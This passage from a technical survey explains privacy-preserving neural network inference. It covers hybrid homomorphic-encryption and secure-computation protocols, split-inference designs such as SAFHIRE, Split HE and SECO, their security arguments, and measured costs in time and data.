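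A garbled circuit needs only one round of communication, however many gates it has. But each bit becomes a key, typically 128 bits long (Balla, 2025, *SecONNds*), so the tables are large. CrypTFlow2 replaced the circuit with a comparison protocol, the approach most later systems use.

Each party splits its share into a leading bit worth 32 and a remainder below 32. The device's 40 is 32 + 8, and the server's 50 is 32 + 18. The two 32s add up to 64, which wraps to zero, so only the remainders matter. They add up to 26, which is below 32, so the value is positive. For −26, with the same server share, the device's remainder would be 20, and the sum of 20 + 18 = 38 would mean a negative value. When only one share has a leading 32, the conclusion is reversed.

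The two parties therefore need to find out whether the device's remainder is greater than 31 − 18 = 13. The device knows 8, the server knows 13, and neither may reveal its number to the other. Yao called this the millionaires' problem, after two millionaires who want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth.

CrypTFlow2 cuts both numbers into short pieces, usually of four bits. For each piece, one party prepares answers for all 16 values the other party might have: is it smaller, and is it equal? It scrambles the answers with random bits, and the other party picks one by oblivious transfer. This leaves them with shares of each answer. One number is smaller than another if its high piece is smaller, or if the high pieces are equal and its low piece is smaller:

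smaller = smaller_high ⊕ (equal_high ∧ smaller_low)

The symbol ⊕ means addition of bits modulo 2, which each side can do alone. The symbol ∧ means multiplication of bits, which uses up one Beaver triple of single bits.

Balla's SecONNds splits numbers into single bits and doesn't use the tables of 16 answers. It sends fewer than 256 bits to compare two 32-bit numbers, while Cheetah, a system that built on CrypTFlow2, sends about 350. The version that uses the least computation and data combines the bits one after another, which takes 31 successive multiplications. Balla also offers a version that combines them in a tree of pairs. It uses slightly more computation and data but needs only about five successive levels, so it is the better choice on a slow connection.

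After the comparison, the device and server hold shares of a sign bit, and they must still multiply the value by that bit. Suppose the bit is 1, meaning the value is positive, and the device's share of the bit is 0 and the server's is 1. The device offers two messages by oblivious transfer: a random number, 23, and the sum of that number and its share of the value, 63. The server's share of the bit is 1, so it receives 63. The server then offers its own random number, 38, and 38 − 50, which wraps to 52. The device's share of the bit is 0, so it receives 38. Each side adds the number it received and subtracts the random number it chose. The server also adds its share of the value, 50, because its share of the bit is 1. The device ends up with 38 − 23 = 15, and the server with 50 + 63 − 38 = 75, which wraps to 11.

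These are again shares of 26. If the device's bit had also been 1, the sign bit would have been 0, and the same procedure would have produced shares of zero.

MPC stores fractions with a fixed scale, as CKKS does, so the parties must divide one copy of the scale out of every product. They can't simply divide their shares, because the shares may have wrapped around. For example, 40 and 50 are shares of 26 modulo 64. Dividing 26 by 4 and rounding down gives 6, but dividing the shares by 4 gives 10 and 12, which add up to 22. The excess of 16 is a quarter of 64, and the parties need another comparison to know whether to subtract it. Cheetah postpones this division until after ReLU, when the value cannot be negative. The shares then wrap exactly when at least one of them is 32 or more, which the parties can check with a single multiplication of bits. The result can be off by one in the last place,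 an error that neural networks tolerate well.

Comparisons are simple in principle, but doing many of them is slow. In Balla's tests of CrypTFlow2, Cheetah and another system on a small image network, comparisons took more than 60% of the running time but accounted for less than a tenth of the data sent.

### Turning the shares back into a ciphertext

For the next linear layer, the device encrypts its share, 15, and sends it to the server, which adds 11 under encryption. The server again has a ciphertext of 26, and the cycle can repeat. The error is small again because the device has just made this ciphertext. Juvekar and colleagues call the step "an interactive bootstrapping procedure".

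The example is simpler than practice because HE and MPC both wrap around at 64. If the MPC part wrapped at 128 instead, the shares 40 and 50 would add up to 90, not 26, and the parties would need to find out whether the original sum had wrapped before they could correct it. Real systems face this mismatch. Gazelle's way of packing numbers requires a prime modulus, while comparisons are simplest when the modulus is a power of two. With a prime modulus, according to Balla, each comparison must also check whether the sum has passed the modulus.

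CKKS complicates the protocol further because its modulus shrinks during computation and its results are only approximate. Boemer et al. combined CKKS with secret shares in MP2ML, which they presented as the first such application in deep learning. Xu et al. later described their system, BLB, as having the first secure conversion between CKKS and MPC. Their claim to be first depends on the word "secure", because MP2ML had already combined the two.

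BLB also tries to convert less often. It breaks layers into small operations and joins neighboring linear ones, so the server can do several in a row before converting. The joined operations need ciphertexts with more bits, which take more computation to process. Zhu and colleagues instead make each conversion smaller. CKKS works with complex numbers, but earlier conversions used only the real part. Using the imaginary part as well fits twice as many values into each ciphertext sent over the network.

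### Thousands of numbers in one ciphertext

A ciphertext holds many numbers in separate slots, and a single operation acts on all of them at once. Gazelle's ciphertexts have 2,048 slots, each holding a number of about 20 bits.

The difficult part of a layer is adding numbers that sit in different slots. In the toy layer, the server has a ciphertext encrypting (3, 5) and multiplies it slot by slot by (2, 4), which gives (6, 20). To add the two results, it rotates the slots of a copy to get (20, 6) and adds this to the original, so both slots contain 26. With 1,024 inputs, ten rotations are enough, because each rotation and addition halves the number of separate sums that remain.

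Rotations are the slowest of Gazelle's operations, and this method needs ten for every output. It also produces a separate ciphertext for every output. Halevi and Shoup's diagonal method needs fewer rotations and ciphertexts. If the toy layer has a second output with weights 1 and 3, the correct results are 26 and 18. The server multiplies the input (3, 5) by (2, 3), the first weight of the first output and the second weight of the second, to get (6, 15). It then rotates the input to (5, 3) and multiplies by the remaining weights, (4, 1), to get (20, 3). Adding the two products gives (26, 18), so one ciphertext holds both outputs after one rotation.

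Juvekar and colleagues combined the simple and diagonal methods. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs, their formulas give 1,280 rotations for the simple method, 1,023 for the diagonal method and 67 for the combination. Much of the early speed of hybrid protocols came from reducing the number of operations in this way.

Packing can also leak the server's weights. Leftover slots may still contain partial sums, such as 6 and 20, and a device that knows its inputs were 3 and 5 could divide to get the weights, 2 and 4. The server must therefore put random numbers into those slots as well.

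### What changed after Gazelle

MiniONN, which came before Gazelle, used HE only to prepare Beaver triples and then ran the linear layers on shares. Gazelle applied HE to the activations themselves, but the user had to wait while all this encrypted arithmetic ran.

*Delphi*, by Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, moves the encrypted computation to the offline phase, before the device knows its query. The device encrypts random numbers instead, say 11 and 30. The server uses the ciphertexts to compute 2·11 + 4·30 = 142, which wraps to 14, and subtracts its mask of 50. It returns the encrypted result, which the device decrypts to get its share, 28. When the query (3, 5) arrives, the device subtracts its random numbers and sends the differences, which wrap to 56 and 39. The server computes 2·56 + 4·39 = 268 on these unencrypted numbers, which wraps to 12, and adds its mask to get its share, 62.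 The two shares again add up to 26 after wrapping.

The server's online work is thus ordinary multiplication, which a GPU does well. Each query still needs fresh random numbers and encrypted preparation, but that work can run overnight.

Delphi also reduced the number of ReLUs by using a search program to find ones that could be replaced with squares, which take little computation on shares. In their project slides, *DELPHI*, Lehmkuhl, Srinivasan and colleagues report that the most efficient network the program found lost less than 2% in accuracy on a set of small images, but that doing without ReLUs could lower accuracy by more than 10%. Unlike most later systems, Delphi therefore needs the model's owner to change the model.

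CrypTFlow2 did not change the model and used the comparison protocol described above to make the nonlinear steps more efficient. According to Balla, it was ten times as efficient as garbled circuits and the first system to handle ImageNet, a standard collection of large photographs.

Cheetah got rid of rotations by using the fact that ciphertexts encrypt polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials already adds up products of their coefficients. The device encodes (3, 5) as 3 + 5X, and the server encodes its weights in reverse order as 4 + 2X. Then

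(3 + 5X)(4 + 2X) = 12 + 26X + 10X²

and the middle coefficient is the result. The others, 12 and 10, are by-products that would give away the weights, so the server extracts only the useful coefficient. Cheetah's numbers can also wrap at a power of two, which suits the comparisons. And it adopted "silent" oblivious transfer, which generates large numbers of random transfers from a few initial ones with very little communication. Balla credits it with running three times as fast as CrypTFlow2 with less than a tenth of the data.

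Cheetah scatters its results over mostly empty polynomials and arranges them differently from its inputs, so the server cannot feed them straight into another encrypted operation. This hardly matters in an image network, where a ReLU usually follows each linear layer, but it matters more in a transformer, which has several linear operations in a row.

Transformers also multiply whole tables of numbers, whereas the last layer of an image classifier multiplies a single list. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed BOLT to address this because they thought the size of the models and these demanding multiplications had held MPC back. BOLT packs numbers into slots, as Gazelle did, and organizes the multiplication to need fewer rotations. BumbleBee keeps Cheetah's polynomial approach and gathers the scattered results into fewer ciphertexts, which greatly reduces the data sent. Both have their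 own approximations for softmax and GELU but rely on older comparison protocols, CrypTFlow2's in BOLT and Cheetah's version in BumbleBee. Balla criticizes such systems for reducing the number of comparisons without changing the comparison itself, which is the main bottleneck in image networks.

### The same steps in a transformer block

A transformer block contains several linear operations and four nonlinear steps, including two layer normalizations. The protocol of Zhu and colleagues divides the work as follows.

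| Step | Calculation | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | Encrypted activations times the server's weights | HE |
| Attention scores, QKᵀ | Encrypted numbers times encrypted numbers | HE |
| Softmax | Exponentials, a sum and a division | MPC |
| Weighted average of the values | Encrypted numbers times encrypted numbers | HE |
| Output projection | Encrypted numbers times weights | HE |
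| Layer normalization | Squares and division by a square root | MPC |
| Widening to 3,072 numbers per token | Encrypted numbers times weights | HE |
| GELU | Smooth curve applied to each number | MPC |
| Narrowing to 768 numbers per token | Encrypted numbers times weights | HE |
| Layer normalization | Squares and division by a square root | MPC |

Each nonlinear step needs a conversion to shares and another back, so the 12 blocks of BERT-base visit MPC 48 times.

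The attention scores are a problem that Gazelle never had to face, because its encryption only multiplies ciphertexts by numbers the server can read, and neither Q nor K is one. Zhu and colleagues use CKKS to multiply one ciphertext by another. Another solution starts from shares. If the device holds Q₁ and K₁ and the server holds Q₂ and K₂, the scores are

(Q₁ + Q₂)(K₁ + K₂)ᵀ = Q₁K₁ᵀ + Q₁K₂ᵀ + Q₂K₁ᵀ + Q₂K₂ᵀ

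Each side can compute the product of its own two tables. For Q₁K₂ᵀ, the device encrypts Q₁, and the server multiplies the encrypted table by K₂, which the server can read, and masks the result as before. The remaining product works the same way. Juvekar and colleagues suggest using HE for such mixed terms when a network squares its activations.

If one encrypted step outputs numbers in an order the next can't use, the server has to rearrange them under encryption, which requires more rotations. Zhu and colleagues allow only three orderings and choose each to suit the step that follows. Queries and keys come out in the order needed to compute attention scores, and values come out in another. Where rearrangement is unavoidable, the server reorders its weights in advance, which takes almost no computation because they aren't encrypted.

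The smooth functions need more than ReLU's sign test. GELU is very close to zero for inputs below −3 and very close to the input itself for inputs above 3. A typical protocol approximates it between those points with a polynomial, computed using Beaver triples, and uses comparisons to determine which range the input falls in. The parties compute the result for every range, because skipping one would reveal something about the input. They then select the right result without learning which range it came from, as in the ReLU example. Softmax also needs an approximate exponential, and layer normalization needs an approximate inverse square root.

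### What it means to say that the server learns nothing

Cryptographers define this kind of security by comparison with an imaginary helper whom both sides trust. The device would give the helper its input, the server would give it the model, and the helper would return the answer to the device and nothing to the server. A protocol is secure if neither side learns more from taking part in it than it would from this arrangement.

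The proof uses a simulator, a program that must forge everything one party sees during the protocol using only what that party is entitled to know. If the party cannot tell the forgery from a real run, the real messages contain no useful extra information, because someone without the other side's secrets could have written them.

In the toy example, the server receives ciphertexts of 3 and 5. The server's simulator isn't given the input, so it encrypts zeros. Without the secret key, the server cannot distinguish these ciphertexts from the real ones, a property known as semantic security. During the ReLU step the server received 63, which was 40 plus a random number it never saw, so its simulator can supply any random number. The device decrypted 40, and the device's simulator, which isn't given the weights, can encrypt a random number between 0 and 63. At the last layer, the shares must add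 up to the correct answer. The device's simulator is given that answer, so it can choose the final message to fit.

Zhu and colleagues prove their protocol secure by combining such simulators. They start with the record of a real run and replace its messages with simulated ones, one component (an encrypted layer, a conversion, or an MPC step) at a time. If anyone could distinguish the first record from the last, they could also distinguish some pair of neighboring records. Since neighboring records differ in only one component, that component would have to be insecure. Cryptographers call this a "hybrid argument", but the term is unrelated to hybrid protocols.

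The proof takes only a paragraph because it assumes that each component is secure. Proving that the components are secure is harder, especially for the conversions, where approximate numbers and mismatched moduli make mistakes most likely. The result also applies only to semi-honest parties.

The proof also does not cover facts that both sides are supposed to know. Gazelle hides the weights, the size of the filters and even which layers are convolutions, but it reveals the number of layers and the size of each. The server learns the size of the user's picture. Juvekar and colleagues note that padding the network with extra layers and numbers would hide its exact shape but would require more computation.

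## Where can the model be cut, and who computes which part?

A hybrid protocol cuts the model inside every layer, and neither the device nor the server ever reads an activation. Most of the faster designs avoid some of the cryptographic work by revealing activations to the device, activations to the server, or part of the weights to the device. Designs that spread the model over several servers can keep everything hidden, but only if the servers' operators don't combine the data they hold.

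### Cutting by depth

The oldest arrangement, which goes back to Neurosurgeon, runs the first layers on the device and the rest on the server. With a later cut, the device does more of the computation but usually has less data to send.

A cut anywhere in the first 19 layers of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, sends more numbers than the input picture contains, and a later cut leaves the server almost nothing to do. The picture is 32 by 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 numbers. The first convolution, a linear layer that slides small filters over the picture, produces 16 filtered copies at full size, or 16,384 numbers. The activation stays that large through layer 7, then falls to 8,192 numbers for layers 8 to 13 and to 4,096 for layers 14 to 19. The network then averages these down to 64 numbers.

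Networks for larger images offer better places to cut. ResNet-34 takes an input of 150,528 numbers, and its activations become smaller than the input about a quarter of the way through. After that, cutting later reduces traffic but gives the device more work, so the best cut depends on whether the device or the connection is slower.

In a language model, by contrast, every block passes on a table of the same size, so moving the cut doesn't change the traffic. The only other reason to cut late is privacy, but the reconstruction attacks on text succeeded at almost any depth when the attacker had the weights.

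### Linear layers on the server, nonlinear steps on the device

Activations reveal the query, but the user already knows the query. As far as the user's privacy is concerned, the device can therefore read every activation and compute the nonlinear steps itself, without MPC. Biswas, Chartier and colleagues (2025), in *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, built a system called SAFHIRE on this idea. (Their "hybrid" refers to the division between device and server. SAFHIRE uses HE but no MPC.)

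The toy layer from before has inputs 3 and 5 and outputs 26 and 18. The device encrypts 3 and 5 and sends them to the server. The server computes the two outputs under encryption, swaps their order and returns them. The device decrypts 18 and 26, applies ReLU to each, encrypts the results and sends them back. The server then undoes the swap and starts on the next layer. The swap doesn't change the results because ReLU treats each number separately.

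This arrangement avoids the two most troublesome parts of FHE. Each layer starts with fresh ciphertexts, so the error never grows large enough to require bootstrapping. Bootstrapping took 63 to 82% of the running time of Orion, an FHE-only system that Biswas and colleagues used for comparison. The device computes ReLU exactly, so the server doesn't need a polynomial to approximate it.

The device computes little. In a convolution with 3-by-3 filters over 64 channels, each output takes 576 multiplications on the server and a single ReLU on the device. Running ResNet-18 on one image took the device between 0.3 and 5.7 seconds on a single processor thread, and took the server at least 65 times as long. But the device must stay connected and respond after every layer, whereas with Orion it sends one message and waits.

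SAFHIRE uses a relative of the HE scheme TFHE, which works on whole numbers instead of CKKS's approximate ones. The model's owner therefore has to train a version of the network with weights and activations coarsely rounded, typically to 4 bits each. The sums within a layer need more bits, and Biswas and colleagues tested limits of 8, 12 and 16. The table gives the fastest single-threaded run at each setting over a 1.25-megabyte-per-second connection, with accuracy in brackets where they report it.

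| Network and pictures | Orion | SAFHIRE, 8 bits | SAFHIRE, 12 bits | SAFHIRE, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 32 × 32 pixels | 867 s (91.7%) | 114 s | 131 s (89.6%) | 189 s (90.0%) |
| ResNet-18, 64 × 64 pixels | 1,254 s (57.0%) | 452 s | 521 s (53.2%) | 739 s (53.2%) |
| ResNet-34, 224 × 224 pixels | 10,820 s | 3,164 s | 3,739 s (49.5%) | 5,298 s (70.2%) |

SAFHIRE is clearly faster than FHE, but its advantage is smaller than its headline 7.6-fold speedup over Orion suggests. That figure comes from ResNet-20 at 8 bits, a setting missing from the accuracy comparison. At 12 bits, the same network is 6.6 times as fast as Orion and about two percentage points less accurate. The largest network loses 20 points at 12 bits, so it needs 16 bits, which reduces the speedup to 2.0. SAFHIRE still takes almost an hour and a half to classify one large photograph on a single thread.

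SAFHIRE gives each number its own ciphertext during the computation. The server's slowest job is packing the outputs into a few ciphertexts before returning them, which takes many "key switches", operations that convert a ciphertext from one key to another. The device can take over part of this job by sending extra encrypted versions of its input. At 12 bits, this reduces the key switches from 4.16 per output to 1.16, or to 0.16 if the device sends still more versions.

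The extra ciphertexts save server time but increase traffic. For ResNet-18 at 12 bits, the reported times imply about 80 megabytes of traffic without the extra ciphertexts, 131 with some and 499 with the most. Over the slow connection, the middle option was fastest, at 521 seconds. The largest option took 777 seconds because sending the additional data added more time than the server saved. Traffic reached 170 megabytes for ResNet-20 at the corresponding setting, and as much as 3.4 gigabytes for ResNet-34.

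An A100 GPU shortens the computation so much that the connection speed matters more. The fastest ResNet-20 run took 25.7 seconds, with 11.3 spent computing and 14.4 spent sending 18 megabytes at 1.25 megabytes per second. Sending the larger setting's 170 megabytes would have taken 136 seconds. These transfer estimates divide the data size by the connection speed and ignore round-trip delay, which would add only 1.4 seconds for about 20 rounds at 70 milliseconds each.

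All these results are for image networks. Biswas and colleagues expect the approach to suit any model that alternates linear and nonlinear steps. A transformer would also need a way to compute attention scores, because SAFHIRE's server, like Gazelle's, multiplies encrypted numbers only by unencrypted ones.

Concrete-ML, an open-source library from the encryption company Zama, had already divided the work in this way. It lets developers run some layers on the device in plaintext and others on the server under encryption, an arrangement Zama calls "hybrid models". Like SAFHIRE, Concrete-ML needs a round trip for every encrypted layer, so it is a fairer comparison than Orion for SAFHIRE's cryptography. With 32 threads, SAFHIRE needed up to 7.4 times less computing time than Concrete-ML. Concrete-ML also returns the outputs of the encrypted layers in their true order, which leaves the model's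 owner exposed.

### Does shuffling protect the model?

A dishonest user who receives a linear layer's true outputs can work out the layer's weights by sending a series of chosen inputs. Hybrid protocols prevent this by masking the outputs, while SAFHIRE relies on shuffling them.

Biswas and colleagues examined what a user could still learn by sending made-up inputs. In the first layer, the user can recover the weights but not which output they belong to. In later layers, the server also shuffles the inputs, so by their analysis the user learns only how often each weight value occurs. The server can't shuffle the last layer's output because the device has to know which score belongs to which class, so the user can recover each class's weights there, but not the order of the inputs they apply to.

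They consider this safe because a layer with 512 outputs has 512! possible orders, far too many to try. That number overstates the difficulty, because reordering a network's hidden units and the next layer's weights to match doesn't change the function the network computes. Someone trying to copy the model therefore needs only an order that is consistent from one layer to the next, which doesn't have to be the original.

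The paper's other defense is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer's view can depend on any one secret value. Under the theorem, shuffling strengthens this protection if random noise already gives each output some of it. Biswas and colleagues measured the errors that packing leaves in the ciphertexts and found that the errors follow a bell curve, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove they give each output that initial protection.

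Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Shuffling is Not Enough* that the condition cannot hold as long as the device gets correct results. Correct decryption requires errors small enough to round away, so an output of 26 that arrives as 26.2 can still be read as 26. They also found that d + 1 queries are enough to compute an exact summary of the weights in a layer with d inputs, however the server shuffles the outputs. With this method they recovered all the linear layers of a SAFHIRE-style ResNet-20 without error, using 5,712 queries. The method also worked layer by layer on larger image networks, including a vision transformer.

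Such a summary can identify a model, show which other model it descends from and help someone copy it, so it is a serious leak for an owner who wants to keep the weights secret. SAFHIRE's October 2026 revision still states that its developers know of no reconstruction attack that can exploit shuffled values. It suggests that the server can add enough noise to meet the theorem's condition. This would reduce accuracy, and Biswas and colleagues leave measuring the loss to future work. Kim and Lee, however, say that suppressing the leak makes the model useless.

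None of this weakens the protection of the user's query, because the server still sees only ciphertexts. SAFHIRE is therefore a reasonable design for a model whose weights are public or not worth stealing. The owner of a valuable model would do better with masking.

### Protecting only some of the layers

C2PI saves time by protecting only the first layers, but the user bears the privacy risk. It assumes that after enough layers nobody can reconstruct the input image.

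Later results don't support this premise as a general rule. It fails outright for text, as Thomas and colleagues showed with activations from deep layers. It is partly right for images, because reconstructions get worse with depth, but attacks have kept improving since C2PI appeared. C2PI's boundaries may still hold, but the server can store the activations, so a user who sends a face or a medical scan today also has to worry about the attacks of the next few years.

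Another weakness of C2PI is that the server's operator can see the result, because the server finishes the computation alone on readable numbers. If the network classifies X-rays, the operator learns the diagnosis even if the X-ray can't be reconstructed.

*Split HE* (Pereteanu, Alansary and Passerat-Palmbach, 2022) does the opposite and exposes part of the model. The server keeps the first and last layers, and the device receives the middle ones in plaintext. The device encrypts the image, and the server runs the first layers under encryption and returns the result. The device decrypts it, computes the middle layers at full speed, encrypts the output and sends it back for the last layers. The protocol needs only two round trips, however many middle layers there are, and the server sees only ciphertexts.

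The test network had 700,000 weights and classified small pictures with 90.1% accuracy. The server kept one layer at the start and between one and four at the end. Pereteanu and colleagues tested how much a dishonest user could copy by training replacements for the server's layers on up to 5,000 of the original training pictures. The table shows the results with 5,000 pictures.

| Layers the server keeps at the end | Time per picture | Accuracy of the copying attack |
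|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 s | 59.4% |
| 2 | 4.8 s | 57.6% |
| 3 | 11.3 s | 53.0% |
| 4 | 28.6 s | 42.2% |

Each layer the server keeps makes the copy worse and the wait longer, and the fourth has the largest effect on both. Traffic was about 4 megabytes per picture, not counting 641 megabytes of keys for rotating ciphertexts. On a network used in earlier work, Split HE took 3.6 seconds and Delphi took 47.3 on the same machine. But Delphi hides all the weights while Split HE reveals most of them, and much of the time saved comes from that difference rather than from better cryptography.

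The evidence that the exposed model is safe is weak. Pereteanu and colleagues compare their results with an earlier design that cuts the model into two parts, from which the same attack produced a copy with 98% fidelity. They describe the conditions as the same, but the attack on the earlier design used handwritten digits, while their figures come from color photographs, which are much harder to classify. They also give no figure for a network trained on the 5,000 pictures without the middle layers, so it's unclear how much those layers helped the attacker. The 59% is also not a worst case, because the device decrypts the output of the server's first convolution unshuffled, and Biswas and colleagues found that a user can recover a layer exactly in that situation.

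A separate test measured how well a user could tell which pictures the owner had trained the network on. The attack was right 52.3% of the time, little better than a coin toss, and 59.6% when the attacker had far more data. These results are more reassuring about the privacy of training data, such as a hospital's patient records, than about the protection of the model.

### Spreading the model over several servers

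Additional servers can take over work that MPC normally requires of the device. *SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) divides the model among a gateway server and two remote ones. The user and the gateway run the first layers with Delphi's protocol. The three servers then run the remaining layers among themselves, and the user only has to wait for the encrypted result.

Simply running Delphi twice, first between the user and the gateway and then between the gateway and a single remote server, would not be safe. In the second run, the gateway alone would choose the masks that hide the activations. If the operators of the gateway and the remote server colluded, they could remove the masks and use the weights of the earlier layers to reconstruct the user's input.

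In SECO, each server contributes its own part of every mask:

r = r_A + r_B + r_C

Any two servers that collude still lack the third part. The servers likewise share one public key but split the secret key three ways, so they can decrypt only if all three take part. The user supplies the mask at the layer where the gateway hands over to the remote servers.

The remote servers also hold the weights of the later layers in shares, W = W_B + W_C. Each server multiplies the masked activation by its own share, and a garbled circuit combines the results and applies ReLU. One server prepares the circuit and the other evaluates it, so the gateway doesn't have to take part in these layers during a query.

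SECO therefore protects the user even if any two of the three operators collude, provided that all three follow the protocol. The model's owner has less protection, because the two remote servers together hold all the weights of the later layers and can recover them by adding their shares. Chen and Khisti assume that outside companies run these servers and argue that giving them random shares doesn't compromise the model, but this is true only for each server alone. The threat model also excludes a user who colludes with a server.

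With ResNet-32, a SECO user spent up to 9.9 times less time taking part in a query than a Delphi user, sent and received up to 18.5 times less data, and waited up to 2.6 times less for the answer. SECO did best when the gateway held only two layers. When the gateway held fewer than ten, SECO could run on a device with 2 gigabytes of memory, but Delphi could not. The user doesn't learn the structure of the layers on the remote servers, or how many there are.

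This increases the load on the servers. Total traffic during a query is higher than with Delphi, and preparing 60 layers on the remote servers took 290 seconds and 21.6 gigabytes. Masks and garbled circuits are normally safe for only one use, so a busy service would have to repeat most of that preparation for every query. It could do so before users arrive, but it would need very fast connections between companies that are supposed to be independent.

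*Privacy-Preserving Hierarchical Model-Distributed Inference* (Jafarian Dehkordi, Keshtkarjahromi and Seferoglu, 2024) moves the online work entirely off the cloud and onto clusters of edge servers, which are machines close to the user. In this system, called privateMDI, each cluster handles a run of consecutive layers, using shares of the weights that the cloud prepares in advance. The user sends a masked input to the first cluster and receives a masked answer from the last. The user must also take part in the offline phase, which requires an exchange for every nonlinear layer.

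Each cluster has T + 2 servers. One prepares the garbled circuits and another evaluates them. The weights are split into T + 1 shares, one for each server except the evaluator. Up to T servers in a cluster may collude, but not the two that handle the garbled circuits. The user, the edge servers and the cloud must not collude with one another either. These assumptions are stronger than SECO's in one important respect, because a company that ran all the edge servers could undo the protection by itself.

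On the image network VGG16, privateMDI took 3.63 seconds per picture, while Falcon, a system that shares each query among three servers, took 5.12. Falcon was faster on AlexNet, at 2.11 seconds against 2.73, and more than four times as fast on a very small network. In the larger tests, privateMDI used 24 machines in eight clusters of three. Falcon used only three machines, but they were more powerful than most of privateMDI's.

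Adding clusters speeds up privateMDI because the first cluster can start on a new picture while later clusters finish the previous one. Each picture still has to pass through all the layers in order, so the extra servers help a camera that sends a stream of pictures more than a person waiting for one answer.

Fission, a 2025 system for language models, divides the work much as SAFHIRE does, but among several servers. One group of servers runs the linear layers under MPC. A separate group of "evaluators" receives the results in readable but shuffled form, computes the nonlinear steps and sends them back. Each evaluator gets only some of the values. This avoids MPC's slowest operations and frees the user's device from the work SAFHIRE gives it. But the evaluators, rather than the user, now see the readable activations, so the shuffle has to protect the query itself. Thomas and colleagues easily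 identified tokens from shuffled lists of numbers, so Fission's privacy depends heavily on how widely it mixes its values and on the two groups of servers not colluding.

### Keeping the weights from the device

All of the designs above assume that the user doesn't trust the server. SLIP, published in 2024, is meant for a company that wants customers' devices to do most of the computing but doesn't trust them with the model. It keeps a small, valuable part of the weights on a secure server and puts the rest on the device.

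The division relies on a standard technique, singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. The server keeps the strongest patterns and the device gets what is left:

W = W_server + W_device

Because the layer is linear, each side can multiply an activation by its own part, and the two results add up to the correct output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the 50 strongest patterns take up only about 410,000 numbers, or 2.4% of the original 16.8 million, but without them the device's part is a poor substitute for the model.

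The device could still work out the missing part if it saw enough inputs together with the complete outputs. SLIP therefore masks the activations it gives the device, and the server removes the effect of the masks afterwards, much as in Talaria. Talaria's masks, however, hide the query from the machine that does most of the multiplication, while SLIP's hide the model from it. SLIP's server reads the activations, so users get no more privacy from the server's operator than with plain split inference.

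### Who sees what

The table compares the designs when everyone follows the protocol, except where it describes what a dishonest user could do.

| Design | What the user's device can read | What the servers can read | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split inference | The weights of its own layers and their activations | The activations at the cut and in their own layers | The user trusts the server's operator |
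| Hybrid protocol (HE and MPC) | The answer and the model's architecture | The sizes of the input and the layers | Both sides follow the protocol |
| Concrete-ML, device-and-server mode | The output of every encrypted layer, in order | Ciphertexts | The user doesn't try to work out the weights |
| SAFHIRE | The output of every linear layer, shuffled except in the last | Ciphertexts | The owner can accept a leak of information about the weights |
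| C2PI | The answer | The activations after the protected layers, and the answer | No attack can reconstruct the input from that depth |
| Split HE | The middle layers' weights and the outputs of the server's layers | Ciphertexts | The owner can accept a partial copy, or possibly a better one |
| SECO | The answer and the architecture of the gateway's layers | Masked activations; the gateway's own weights and shares of the others | No server colludes with the user, and the remote servers don't combine their weights |
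| privateMDI | The answer and the number and sizes of the nonlinear layers | Masked activations and shares of the weights | At most T servers in a cluster collude, and never the pair that handles the garbled circuits |
| Fission | The answer | Shares in one group; parts of the shuffled activations in the other | The groups don't collude, and the shuffle resists reconstruction |
| SLIP | Most of the weights and masked activations | The activations | The user trusts the server's operator |

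## How much time, data and hardware does the cryptography cost?

An A100 GPU runs BERT-base in about 4.5 milliseconds. A hybrid protocol that hides every activation takes between two and nine minutes on the same card, depending on the network. The waiting time for one query is roughly

T = C + R·t + D/B

where C is the computing time, R is the number of round trips, t is the round-trip time, D is the amount of data sent and B is the bandwidth.

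Suppose a protocol needs 500 round trips and sends 5 gigabytes. On a long-distance link with a round-trip time of 70 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 70 megabytes per second, the round trips take 35 seconds and the data takes about 71. Between two machines in one building, with a round-trip time of 0.02 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 1 gigabyte per second, the round trips take 0.01 seconds and the data takes 5. The computing time is the same in both cases. A speed measured on a local network is therefore a poor guide to the speed a home user would get.

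### HE and MPC on the same hardware

Huang and colleagues compared FHE with two kinds of MPC on machines with an Nvidia A6000 GPU. For FHE, they ran language models with NEXUS and image networks with the Cheddar library. The first kind of MPC was an improved version of CrypTen, which re-shares numbers bit by bit to compare them. The second used function secret sharing, with Sigma for language models and Orca for image networks. In function secret sharing, a dealer prepares a pair of keys for each nonlinear step before the query arrives. Each party uses its key to compute its share of the result on its own, so the parties exchange far fewer messages.

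The four test models were BERT-Tiny (4.4 million weights), BERT-base (110 million), ResNet-20 (270,000) and ResNet-50 (25.6 million). The table shows how long BERT-base took to process one 128-token text on each of five networks.

| Round-trip time and bandwidth | CrypTen, online phase | CrypTen, both phases | Sigma, online phase | Sigma, both phases | NEXUS (FHE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms, 50 GB/s | 5.2 s | 5.3 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s | 149 s |
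| 0.02 ms, 1 GB/s | 8.2 s | 9.1 s | 2.3 s | 24 s | 149 s |
| 70 ms, 50 GB/s | 182 s | 183 s | 33 s | 38 s | 149 s |
| 70 ms, 1 GB/s | 186 s | 187 s | 34 s | 55 s | 149 s |
| 70 ms, 70 MB/s | 232 s | 243 s | 47 s | 301 s | 149 s |

At 50 gigabytes per second, increasing the round-trip time from 0.02 to 70 milliseconds adds 177 seconds to CrypTen's online phase. Dividing those 177 seconds by the increase of about 70 milliseconds per round trip gives about 2,500 round trips. The same calculation gives about 450 for Sigma.

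FHE is by far the slowest method within a building, but it doesn't get slower with distance. On the slowest link, it is faster than both kinds of MPC when their offline phase is included. With small models, it is faster on every long-distance link, even when only MPC's online phase is counted. For example, ResNet-20 took 1.7 seconds under FHE, about 7 with Orca and 14 with CrypTen.

Some of these results are estimates. The largest layer of BERT-base did not fit in the GPU's memory under FHE, so Huang and colleagues timed a smaller layer and scaled the result up. They did the same for several layers of ResNet-50, which gave 164 seconds. They did not need to scale the FHE times for the two small models. For MPC, they ran both parties on one machine, counted the messages and bytes, and calculated the network time from those counts.

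They also did not measure any hybrid protocols, and only expect them to fall somewhere between FHE and MPC.

### What the offline phase adds

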